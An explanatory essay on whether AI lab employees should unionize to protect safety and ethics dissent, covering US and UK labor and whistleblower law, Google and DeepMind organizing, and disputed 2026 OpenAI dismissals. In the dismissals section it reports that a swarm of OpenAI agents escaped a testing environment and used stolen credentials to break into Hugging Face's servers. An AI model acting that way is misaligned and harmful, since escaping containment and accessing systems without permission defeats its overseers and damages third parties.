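# Whether AI lab employees should unionize to protect safety and ethics dissent

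## What could a union add for an employee who objects on safety or ethical grounds?

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Some of their employees object to what their employer does, and some of them, along with outside writers, argue that staff should unionize so that management cannot simply ignore or dismiss objectors. The idea is unfamiliar to most of the staff because white-collar workers in Silicon Valley have had little to do with organized labor, as KQED noted in *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026).

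Dissent on safety or ethical grounds comes in two main kinds. One concerns catastrophic risk, where employees fear that their company is building systems nobody will be able to control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Fortune (2026), he thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would take as much care.

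The other kind concerns what customers do with the models, especially in war and surveillance. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse any Pentagon contract that would use Google's AI for classified work. Kate Andrias of Columbia Law School describes their letter in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026). The signatories argued that Google could be sure of staying out of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance only by rejecting all classified work.

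What a union could do depends on the employee's objection. A contract can release an engineer from a military project, but someone who fears losing control of AI wants the whole company, and perhaps its competitors, to slow down, which is much more to ask of an employer.

### Unions, recognition and bargaining

A union lets workers deal with their employer as a group, mainly through collective bargaining, a negotiation over terms that will bind both sides. Before bargaining starts, the employer normally has to recognize the union, which means accepting that it speaks for the staff. An employer may do this voluntarily or because the law orders it. In the UK, a public body called the Central Arbitration Committee decides whether an employer must recognize a union. Two unions applied to it on behalf of DeepMind staff on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek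 UK Union Ballot* (2026). Recognition covers a bargaining unit, a defined group of jobs such as the research posts at one site.

A members-only union is a looser arrangement that acts only for the employees who join it. Even without a union, US law protects employees from retaliation for some joint action over their working conditions, known as protected concerted activity.

The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. The think tank is referring to people whose jobs AI will change, but lab employees would use the same power to influence how companies make AI.

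### Why a single objector is weak

Resigning is the most visible thing an unhappy employee can do, but people who resign lose all their bargaining power with the company. A contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made this point and compared resigning to a nuclear bomb.

That claim goes too far if it is about influence in general. Coxon's resignation post drew 159 million views, and *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) credits it with moving existential risk to the center of public conversation. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. But Coxon gained an audience outside Anthropic and lost the ability to persuade colleagues at meetings or withhold his work. A twentieth resignation is also unlikely to draw as much attention.

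An employee who stays and objects runs the risk of dismissal. Most employment in the United States is "at will": the company may end it at any time without giving a reason, so long as the real reason is not one that the law forbids. At a frontier lab the person may also forfeit unvested equity, company shares that an employee loses by leaving before a set date. (Whether people with that much at stake would organize is a serious doubt in its own right.)

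Whistleblower law protects people who report specified kinds of wrongdoing, but it doesn't cover many safety and ethical objections. In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argued that the usual protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*). The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024).

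Employees may also stay silent because each is waiting for others to object. Suppose a hundred engineers work on a model, all of them privately think the launch should wait, and each would sign a protest if she knew that thirty-nine others would. A manager can reassign or dismiss one objector with little disruption, but the company cannot launch on time without forty of its engineers. Because nobody knows that enough others would sign, nobody does, and management reasonably concludes that the staff are content.

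Part of the problem in this example is missing information, which a trusted go-between can supply by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only when there are forty. The rest is free riding. A delayed launch benefits everyone who wanted one, whether or not they signed, so each engineer would prefer that someone else take the risk. A union can reduce that risk by spreading it. Members' dues pay for lawyers, and colleagues commit in advance to respond if the company punishes anyone. *Unions for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that unions often support employees who report safety problems, and that people who expect that support are more likely to come forward.

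Lab staff have already dealt with the information problem once without a union. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Signing was probably not very dangerous, because OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too, and the signatories asked for government action without demanding that any employer give something up.

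Employees have more leverage when they can stop work as a group. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse and got him reinstated. *Researchers united*, written by a venture capitalist for Brookings, cites that episode and staff protests against military contracts as evidence that AI researchers may hold more power than their chief executives. *AI worker power is near its peak*, from the newsletter Obsolete, argues that researchers are irreplaceable at present but are working to automate their own jobs, and will lose their leverage if they succeed.

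### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

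In a statement of 9 October, which ABC News carried in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what any of the three had done.

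The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, take the three cases separately:

- Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He says that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without further detail, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter's account is that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood.
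- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means keeping it possible for people to check what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. He says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported it to the executive within minutes.

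The three also deny leaking a story about less monitorable model designs to the news outlet The Information. They mention rumors about a board-level memo too, an allegation they say OpenAI never raised with them. Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. The researchers do not deny that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company or that Wang opened the email. They dispute whether any of this broke a rule that existed at the time and, if so, whether it deserved dismissal. Their account is far more detailed than OpenAI's, but they are defending their reputations, and the public record does not show which account is right.

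### How a just-cause clause would have worked

A just-cause clause is meant to settle those open questions. It allows an employer to dismiss someone only for a proven and sufficient reason, and an arbitrator (a private judge whom both sides agree to accept) can usually review the decision. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had worked under a union contract with this clause, and all three jobs were in the bargaining unit, though US law does not guarantee that for senior staff.

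A union could first have made a difference before the dismissals. When the company called Korbak in for questioning, a union representative could have gone with him, asked which messages to METR were at issue and which policy they broke, and kept a record of the answers. If managers suspected the three over the board memo, the representative could have pressed them to say so. An employee who hears the accusation can reply to it, and sometimes the reply ends the matter. For example, the company could check whether there is a written record of Wang's request to the IT department.

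If OpenAI had dismissed them anyway, the union could have filed a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract, and taken it to arbitration, where the company would have had to prove its case. Arbitrators commonly ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly, whether it treated others the same way for the same conduct, and whether the punishment fits. Korbak's case would depend on whether a clear policy was in force during the investigation. Balesni's would depend most on testimony from the executives who he says knew about his work. In Wang's case, the main question would be whether dismissal was too harsh, since by her account she reported an accident at once.

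An arbitrator who ruled for the researchers could typically have ordered OpenAI to reinstate them with back pay. Their return might have been awkward, since OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and employers that feel this way often prefer to pay a settlement. Even so, managers who know they may have to prove their case have a reason to pause before firing someone.

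With the clause in place, OpenAI might still have won by showing that the three knowingly broke a clear rule on confidential information, even if they did so for the sake of safety. The arbitrator would not have decided whether the rule was wise. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to embed outside safety auditors, as Altman had publicly promised in September, and to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor. A ruling on the three dismissals would not have addressed either request. The researchers also want OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. A just-cause clause encourages an employer to do this, because vague rules are hard to enforce. But the company may then write a strict rule, such as a ban on any contact with evaluators without written approval, and the arbitrator would enforce it.

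### What advocates want in a contract

A contract meant to protect dissent would therefore need other terms besides just cause. Just cause supports most of those terms, though, because a right to speak, for example, does little for an employee whom the company can dismiss the next day on a pretext.

A right to refuse would let an employee decline a project on moral grounds without penalty. DeepMind's organizers in London want one in their agreement. They told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that it should cover technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. A manager can give the work to someone more willing, so whether a refusal stops the project depends on how many colleagues also refuse.

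A union could also negotiate limits on non-disparagement terms, under which former employees may be punished for criticizing the company. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked AI companies to stop using these terms for risk-related concerns, and to set up an anonymous channel through which staff could reach the board and regulators. By then, OpenAI had released its former employees from such agreements after an outcry on social media. This happened without a union, but a company can reverse that kind of decision for new hires, whereas a collective agreement would bind it for as long as the agreement lasts.

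The most ambitious of the four proposals is to give staff a seat in the reviews that decide whether a model is safe to release or a customer is acceptable. DeepMind staff have asked for something similar, an independent ethics oversight body, according to *Why DeepMind workers are right to unionize over Pentagon AI*. Only this proposal would give dissenters influence over the decision itself, so employers have the most reason to resist it. US law does not require them to negotiate over everything a union might raise.

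### Organizing without a recognized union

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued for unionizing in a November 2026 essay, "AI Company Employees Should Unionize". The essay came out of a dispute over whether worried employees should work at the labs at all. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had urged researchers to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Others were promoting a strategy called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes in *Contra Scott on SURA* as quitting immediately and then taking one's concerns to the media and governments.

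Alexander opposed SURA. He supports a global pause in AI development, but he also wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI before the others and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin finds this hard to distinguish from an ordinary race. One weakness of the fallback is that it depends on each company's management using its lead for safety. Employees who stay because they expect this need some way to hold the company to it, and a union could be one.

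Alexander's most practical point is that employees can organize without a government-recognized union. They can start with a list of people willing to act together, a legal fund or a members-only union. None of these requires a ballot or the employer's consent, and any of them could solve the problem of the hundred engineers who do not know what the others think. The protections in the OpenAI example are harder to get this way. An unrecognized group can find a dismissed member a lawyer, publicize the case and threaten a walkout, but it cannot take the company to arbitration under a just-cause clause unless the company has signed a contract containing one.

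## What does the law let a union protect and bargain over?

In the United States, Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to organize, bargain, and engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". An employer that fires people for such activity commits an unfair labor practice. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay.

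Employees who discuss their pay have a strong claim to legal protection. A Vermont company that builds software for the beverage industry fired four employees who had made and shared a spreadsheet of their salaries. The NLRB found the firings unlawful, and in May 2026 a federal appeals court enforced its order in part (NLRB, 2026). Employees who object to what their company makes, or to whom it sells, have a much weaker claim.

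### The limits of Section 7

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court let employees hand out a newsletter on political questions such as the minimum wage, but said that at some point the link between such activities and their interests as employees becomes too weak for the law to protect them. NLRB lawyers relied on that passage in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). Two Microsoft employees had organized a walkout and vigil at the company's headquarters to oppose the technology industry's support for Israel. Microsoft fired them after they ignored requests to move the event off its property. The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition that included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees. The lawyers found this connection to employees' interests too indirect. They also rejected the argument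 that the Israel-related contracts might damage Microsoft's reputation and so, eventually, its employees' pay. They wrote that efforts to change a company's product or managerial policy fall outside Section 7.

Such a memo tells a regional office what to do with one charge and does not bind the Board. In practice it usually ends the matter, because only the agency's General Counsel can bring a case before the Board, and courts do not review her refusal. McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* cites Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer, who notes that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a Board under another administration could decide differently.

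The law may be moving against protesters. Under a 2024 Board decision about Home Depot, Section 7 can apply when better working conditions are only one of several goals. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) reports that the current General Counsel, Crystal Carey, will ask the Board to overturn that decision.

Legal protection therefore depends partly on how a protest is worded. A letter from lab engineers that asks only for the end of a Pentagon contract probably has no protection. A letter asking management not to discipline anyone who declines to work on the contract concerns assignments and discipline, which are working conditions. But the Microsoft memo quotes an appeals court's warning against "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one", so the engineers would need to show that they really wanted protection from discipline.

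Employees can also lose protection through the way they protest. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians in a contract dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programs but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. A researcher who tells reporters that her employer's model is dangerous runs a similar risk unless she ties the criticism to a dispute over working conditions. Employees can lose protection for knowingly or maliciously false statements too, as SHRM notes. In September 2026, the Board dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

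The limit on sharing confidential information is probably the hardest one for safety staff. A Netflix employee raised employment issues on Blind, an anonymous forum for verified employees, and included a password-protected link to internal business information. Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Lawfully Fired Link-Leaking Worker, NLRB Lawyers Say* (2026) reports that the agency's lawyers thought the post lost its protection because of the link. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins*, they reasoned partly that the employee could have reached coworkers without it. At a frontier lab, though, the evidence for a safety concern is often an unpublished test result, and a complaint without that evidence is easier to dismiss.

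### The SpaceX letter

The best-known test of Section 7 among engineers began in 2022, when SpaceX employees circulated an open letter calling the chief executive, Elon Musk, a "distraction and embarrassment". They asked the company to distance itself from his online comments and to reaffirm its harassment policies, so their letter, unlike the Microsoft protest, had a link to working conditions. SpaceX fired eight of the engineers involved, who filed charges that November. On 3 January 2024, an NLRB regional director issued a complaint accusing the company of illegal interrogation, surveillance and retaliation, as Fortune (2024) reported. SpaceX said it had fired the engineers for breaking company policies.

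The Board never decided who was right. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the agency's structure is unconstitutional because the president cannot freely remove its members and judges. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, halted the proceedings, and in August 2025 it held that SpaceX would probably win that argument (Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*).

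SpaceX also argued that it came under a different statute, the Railway Labor Act, which covers railroads and airlines. A separate agency, the National Mediation Board, administers that act. The NLRB's General Counsel at first rejected the argument, but after a change of administration her successor asked the Mediation Board for its opinion. The engineers contended that SpaceX chooses its customers and is not a licensed air carrier. In *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), issued in January, the Mediation Board replied that rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners and that SpaceX advertises its launches to the public, and it classed the company as a common carrier by air. On 9 February the NLRB dropped the case for lack of jurisdiction.

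The engineers' only remaining case is a separate 2024 lawsuit. *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request* (Brittain, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to send that suit to private arbitration. The engineers had signed arbitration agreements, but a federal law lets people take sexual harassment disputes to court anyway. Employees fired over a letter about model safety could not use that exception.

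An AI lab that doesn't launch rockets would have little basis for claiming to be an airline. Any employer can raise the constitutional argument, but it is less likely to stop a case outside the Fifth Circuit. Proskauer notes that the Third and Ninth Circuits have let the NLRB's proceedings continue while courts consider the argument. Still, the engineers waited more than three years for a ruling on their letter and did not get one.

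### What an American employer must negotiate

A recognized union can demand negotiations over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. Other lawful topics are permissive, meaning either side may raise them and the other may decline to discuss them.

The Supreme Court made this distinction in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958). The company had refused to sign any contract without a clause requiring the union to poll employees on management's last offer before striking. The Court held that Borg-Warner could propose the clause but could not make it a condition of signing a contract. The same rule applies to unions, so a union breaks the law if it strikes to force a permissive demand. Even on a mandatory subject, the employer only has to negotiate in good faith and may reject the union's proposals.

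In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed the cleaners, who had recently voted for a union. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. It also said that employers must bargain over work rules and the order of layoffs, but not over choices about "product type and design", which affect employment only indirectly. If a decision directly affects jobs but is about the direction of the business, the employer must bargain only when the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the company.

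Neither case involved anything like an AI lab, so how the contract terms that advocates want would fare is a matter of inference:

- A right to refuse has the best claim to be mandatory, because it concerns assignments and discipline. A lab would answer that if enough people can refuse, the clause decides which products get built. The union could weaken that objection by asking only for reassignment, leaving management free to give the project to someone else.
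- A seat in safety reviews is probably permissive if the review decides whether a model ships, since that is a choice about the product. The union could still insist on negotiating over how staff raise concerns and what protects them from punishment when they do.
- A ban on military contracts is almost certainly permissive. The union could demand talks about the effects of a contract, for example if staff suddenly needed security clearances.

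A contractual right to refuse work could also help protect an employee who objects alone. Section 7 protects concerted action, so it usually doesn't cover an employee who acts on her own. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck because he thought its brakes were faulty. His union's contract allowed drivers to refuse unsafe vehicles, and the Supreme Court held that by invoking that right, he was acting in concert with the colleagues who had won it. An engineer whose union contract had a similar clause could make the same argument.

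A lab may agree to a permissive term, and the union can then enforce it as a contract, but the term is less protected than a mandatory one. If the company breaks it during the contract, the union can go to an arbitrator or a court but not to the NLRB. When the contract expires, the company can generally drop the term, whereas most mandatory terms stay in force while the two sides negotiate a new agreement.

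### Supervisors, managers and strikers

The Act does not cover supervisors, whom it defines by their duties, not their titles. Anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees can count as a supervisor, which may include a research lead with a small team. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, who make and carry out the employer's policies. Section 7 generally does not prevent a lab from firing a supervisor or manager for signing a protest letter.

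Safety researchers with a real vote on whether a model ships might lose the right to bargain, because the law excludes managers. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that professors who effectively controlled courses, grading and admissions standards were managers and so had no right to bargain. A purely advisory role carries less risk, but the company can ignore the researchers' advice.

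More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return in 2023. The law firm Constangy thought Section 7 might protect them (*What employers can learn from the OpenAI drama*). But with so many employees signing, some were surely supervisors, and Section 7 would not have protected them.

Employees who strike also risk losing their places to replacements. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire permanent replacements for strikers. The employer cannot fire the strikers for striking, and they have first claim on suitable vacancies, but they may wait a long time. Strikers protesting an unfair labor practice can normally have their jobs back at once. A strike over pay or a right to refuse carries the risk of permanent replacement, though a lab would struggle to replace a large research team quickly.

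### Recognition in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain a union that an employer turns down can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). The procedure appears in the CAC's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, which covers applications from 30 October 2026 and so applies to the DeepMind case:

1. The union asks the employer in writing to recognize it for a defined bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to answer, and if it offers to negotiate, there are 20 more for talks.
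2. The union then applies to the CAC, which checks that the employer has at least 21 workers and that at least 10% of the proposed unit belong to the union.
3. If the two sides cannot agree on the bargaining unit, the CAC decides it. Its first concern is whether the unit is compatible with effective management, so an employer can argue for a larger one in which the union has less support.
4. If more than half of the unit are members, the CAC normally declares the union recognized without a vote. Otherwise it orders a secret ballot.

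Only people who were in the unit on the day of the application can vote, which stops an employer from diluting support by hiring. A union that loses cannot apply again for the same unit for three years.

A union that wins recognition has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the right does not cover the ethical demands at DeepMind. If the two sides cannot agree how to negotiate, the CAC sets a procedure that courts will enforce, but that procedure does not require the employer to accept any particular terms.

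A voluntary agreement can go further. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 lists the allocation of work and discipline among the possible subjects of collective bargaining, so an agreement can include a right to refuse work. A company can also agree to a safety-review seat. But British collective agreements are not legally binding unless they say so in writing, so the union would want that wording or a matching term in each employee's contract.

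### Ballots and access after the 2025 reforms

The Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the rules in stages. The UK government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that since 6 April 2026 a union no longer has to show at the outset that most of the bargaining unit would probably support it, and needs only a simple majority of the votes cast.

Before that, as Osborne Clarke explains, the votes in favor also had to equal at least 40% of the whole unit. In a unit of 1,200 with 50% turnout, 600 people vote. The union needed 480 of those votes, or 80%, under the old rule. It now needs 301. If turnout was below 40%, the union could not have won even with every vote cast. The old rule made no difference once turnout reached about 80%, because a majority of the votes was then already 40% of the unit.

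The 10% membership test remains, so a union in this example needs 120 members to apply. Ministers can lower the threshold to as little as 2%, which would be 24 members, but they must consult first.

Since 30 October 2026, unions have also had a right of access to workplaces, in person and online. The right applies to employers with 21 or more workers, and the union needs neither recognition nor any minimum support (CMS, *Trade union access rights*). An employer has 15 working days to answer a request and 25 more to negotiate, after which the union has 15 to apply to the CAC (Lewis Silkin, *Trade union access rights*, 2026). Fines for persistent refusal can reach £500,000 (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

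### Dismissal and strikes in Britain

The 1992 Act makes it automatically unfair, from the first day of employment, to dismiss an employee for union membership or for taking part in union activities at an appropriate time. During a recognition case, the CAC can also act against an employer that dismisses or threatens someone to influence the outcome. If that person is a union official, the CAC can declare the union recognized without a ballot. But Britain has no general equivalent of Section 7, so colleagues who write a joint letter without a union have no special protection as a group.

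Strikers are somewhat safer than in the United States. Since February 2026, employees have been protected from unfair dismissal for taking part in industrial action however long it lasts, whereas the protection previously ended after 12 weeks (*Trade union requirements*, another government page). The union must first hold a ballot and give the employer notice, and the strike must concern a trade dispute, which mainly covers matters such as working conditions, duties or discipline.

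An ethical strike could fail on that last condition. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held in *BBC v Hearn* that there was no trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that the union could have created one by asking for a contract term that excused its members from such broadcasts. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross answered that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by demanding a suitable clause. DeepMind staff would have a better case if they objected to building military systems themselves than if they wanted Google to build none.

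### How whistleblower law differs

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over a complaint linked to their working conditions, and they may take that complaint to the press. Whistleblower law usually protects a person who acts alone, even if the report has nothing to do with working conditions, but it covers only certain kinds of reports made to certain recipients.

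California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest fit for frontier labs. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they protect safety evaluators but not most product engineers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Reports to an independent evaluator such as METR are not covered, which is relevant to Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI. The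 act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it offers little protection to an employee who objects to a Pentagon contract.

An older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or to a superior. It may help engineers outside the safety teams, if they can point to a law that the company is breaking. A former engineer at Musk's company xAI sued in a California court in June 2026, saying that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the chatbot Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

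British whistleblower law is broader. It covers workers in any job who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety, and that the disclosure is in the public interest. They can go to their employer or to a regulator on an official list. The law protects telling a journalist or an outside expert only if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances and, usually, if the worker has already raised the matter or has good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up.

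Britain also protects some refusals. An employee may take appropriate steps to protect herself or others from danger that she reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he considered unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "others" can include the public. But an engineer who feared a model's long-term effects would struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

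The table applies these rules to four things a dissenting employee might do, assuming the employee is not a supervisor or manager and has no special contract terms.

| Act | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Group letter to managers | Section 7 protects it if better working conditions are a real objective. A letter purely about customers or model releases probably has no protection, unless whistleblower law applies. | Strong protection if the letter is a union activity at an appropriate time. Otherwise signatories depend on whistleblower law and ordinary unfair-dismissal rules. |
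| Refusing a project | Usually unprotected, even for a group that refuses one project and keeps working on others. A full strike over working conditions has protection, but the employer may hire permanent replacements. | The employer may discipline someone who refuses a lawful and reasonable instruction. Exceptions cover serious and imminent danger and properly balloted industrial action. |
| Giving confidential safety information to an outsider | Section 7 is unlikely to help. SB 53 protects safety staff who report qualifying dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not to a journalist or an independent evaluator. | Whistleblower law can protect a report to the right regulator. The conditions for a journalist or an independent evaluator are stricter. |
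| Covert slowdown | Unprotected. The employer may dismiss those who take part. | A breach of contract. Protection for industrial action requires a ballot and notice to the employer, so a secret slowdown cannot qualify. |

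## What has organizing at Google and DeepMind achieved?

In 2018, without a union, Google employees pushed the company out of Project Maven, a military contract. Unions have since won better pay for some of Google's contractors and looser limits on what staff may discuss, but they have not changed a military contract. Staff at DeepMind in London hope to achieve more through formal union recognition, and their case was still open in early December 2026.

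### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017, but most Google employees found out only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for human review and was not for offensive use.

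On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles had some effect at first. That October Google pulled out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

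The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google later won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance. It could do this on its own because the principles were company policy, not part of a collective agreement. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, and a Google colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

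### The Alphabet Workers Union

Employees of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced the Alphabet Workers Union on 4 January 2021, with just over 400 members. The union is open to all employees and contractors. It collects dues, pays organizers and elects a board, and the Communications Workers of America backs it, as Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management*.

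The Alphabet Workers Union is a members-only union. Recognition usually requires a majority vote in a bargaining unit, which 400 people could not win in a company with more than 130,000 employees. Contractors work for other firms and would normally have had to vote separately. The members-only form let everyone join at once, but it left Alphabet with no duty to bargain with them. Alphabet has never recognized the union, and Google said at the launch that it would keep dealing with its employees directly. Around 2023, the union put its membership at about 1,400, which would have been less than 1% of Alphabet's staff even if all of them had been direct employees.

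The union has achieved the most for contractors. One of its first legal complaints concerned a data center in South Carolina. Google settled it by promising, in a notice posted there, not to discipline workers for discussing "wage rates, bonuses, hours and working conditions", according to The Star's *Google promises not to muzzle staff on pay, settling labour case* (2021). In January 2023, after a union campaign, contractors who rate the quality of Google's search results got a raise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14.

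Some small units of contractors also won votes for union recognition. Sales staff for Google Fiber in Kansas City voted 9–1 for the union in 2022. A team in Austin that worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41–0 in 2023. The NLRB treated Google as a joint employer of the Austin team, but Google said it did not employ them and refused to bargain. It had still not negotiated with the team when Cognizant's contract ended in early 2024 and they lost their jobs.

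The union has also won a concession for direct employees. After Google lost an antitrust case over its search business in 2024, it told staff not to discuss the case, and the union complained to the NLRB. PYMNTS reported that, in a settlement, Google told its workforce it would stop enforcing overly broad limits on such discussion. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) later called speaking on these matters "a right we've had to fight to get Google to recognize".

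Both settlements made Google respect rights that its workers already had under Section 7. This is useful because few individuals will take a company of Google's size to the labor board alone. But the settlements did not give workers influence over what Google builds or sells, and the union cannot show that it has won any.

### Dismissals over Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel's public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), its terms forbid the companies to shut down the service or deny it to particular government bodies. Google therefore could not easily leave even if its managers wanted to. Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

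On 16 April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that the company drop the contract. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid organized the sit-ins. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, and the total reached about 50 within a week. The company said they had disrupted the workplace and kept colleagues from working. The organizers replied that some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby, which Google denied.

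A group of the dismissed workers then filed charges with the NLRB, claiming that Google had retaliated against them for protected concerted activity. There is no public sign that the charges led to a ruling or reinstatement. The charges were weak because the protesters objected mainly to a customer, as the Microsoft employees did, and because the Supreme Court has allowed employers to dismiss sit-down strikers since 1939.

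Google's earlier dismissals of activists show how slowly a labor case can move even when the labor board sides with workers. In 2020 an NLRB regional director accused Google of firing employees to discourage protected activism. One of the fired employees, Laurence Berland, settled privately on undisclosed terms in September 2021, when a trial over other dismissals was in its third week, according to Fortune (2021). Google denied wrongdoing.

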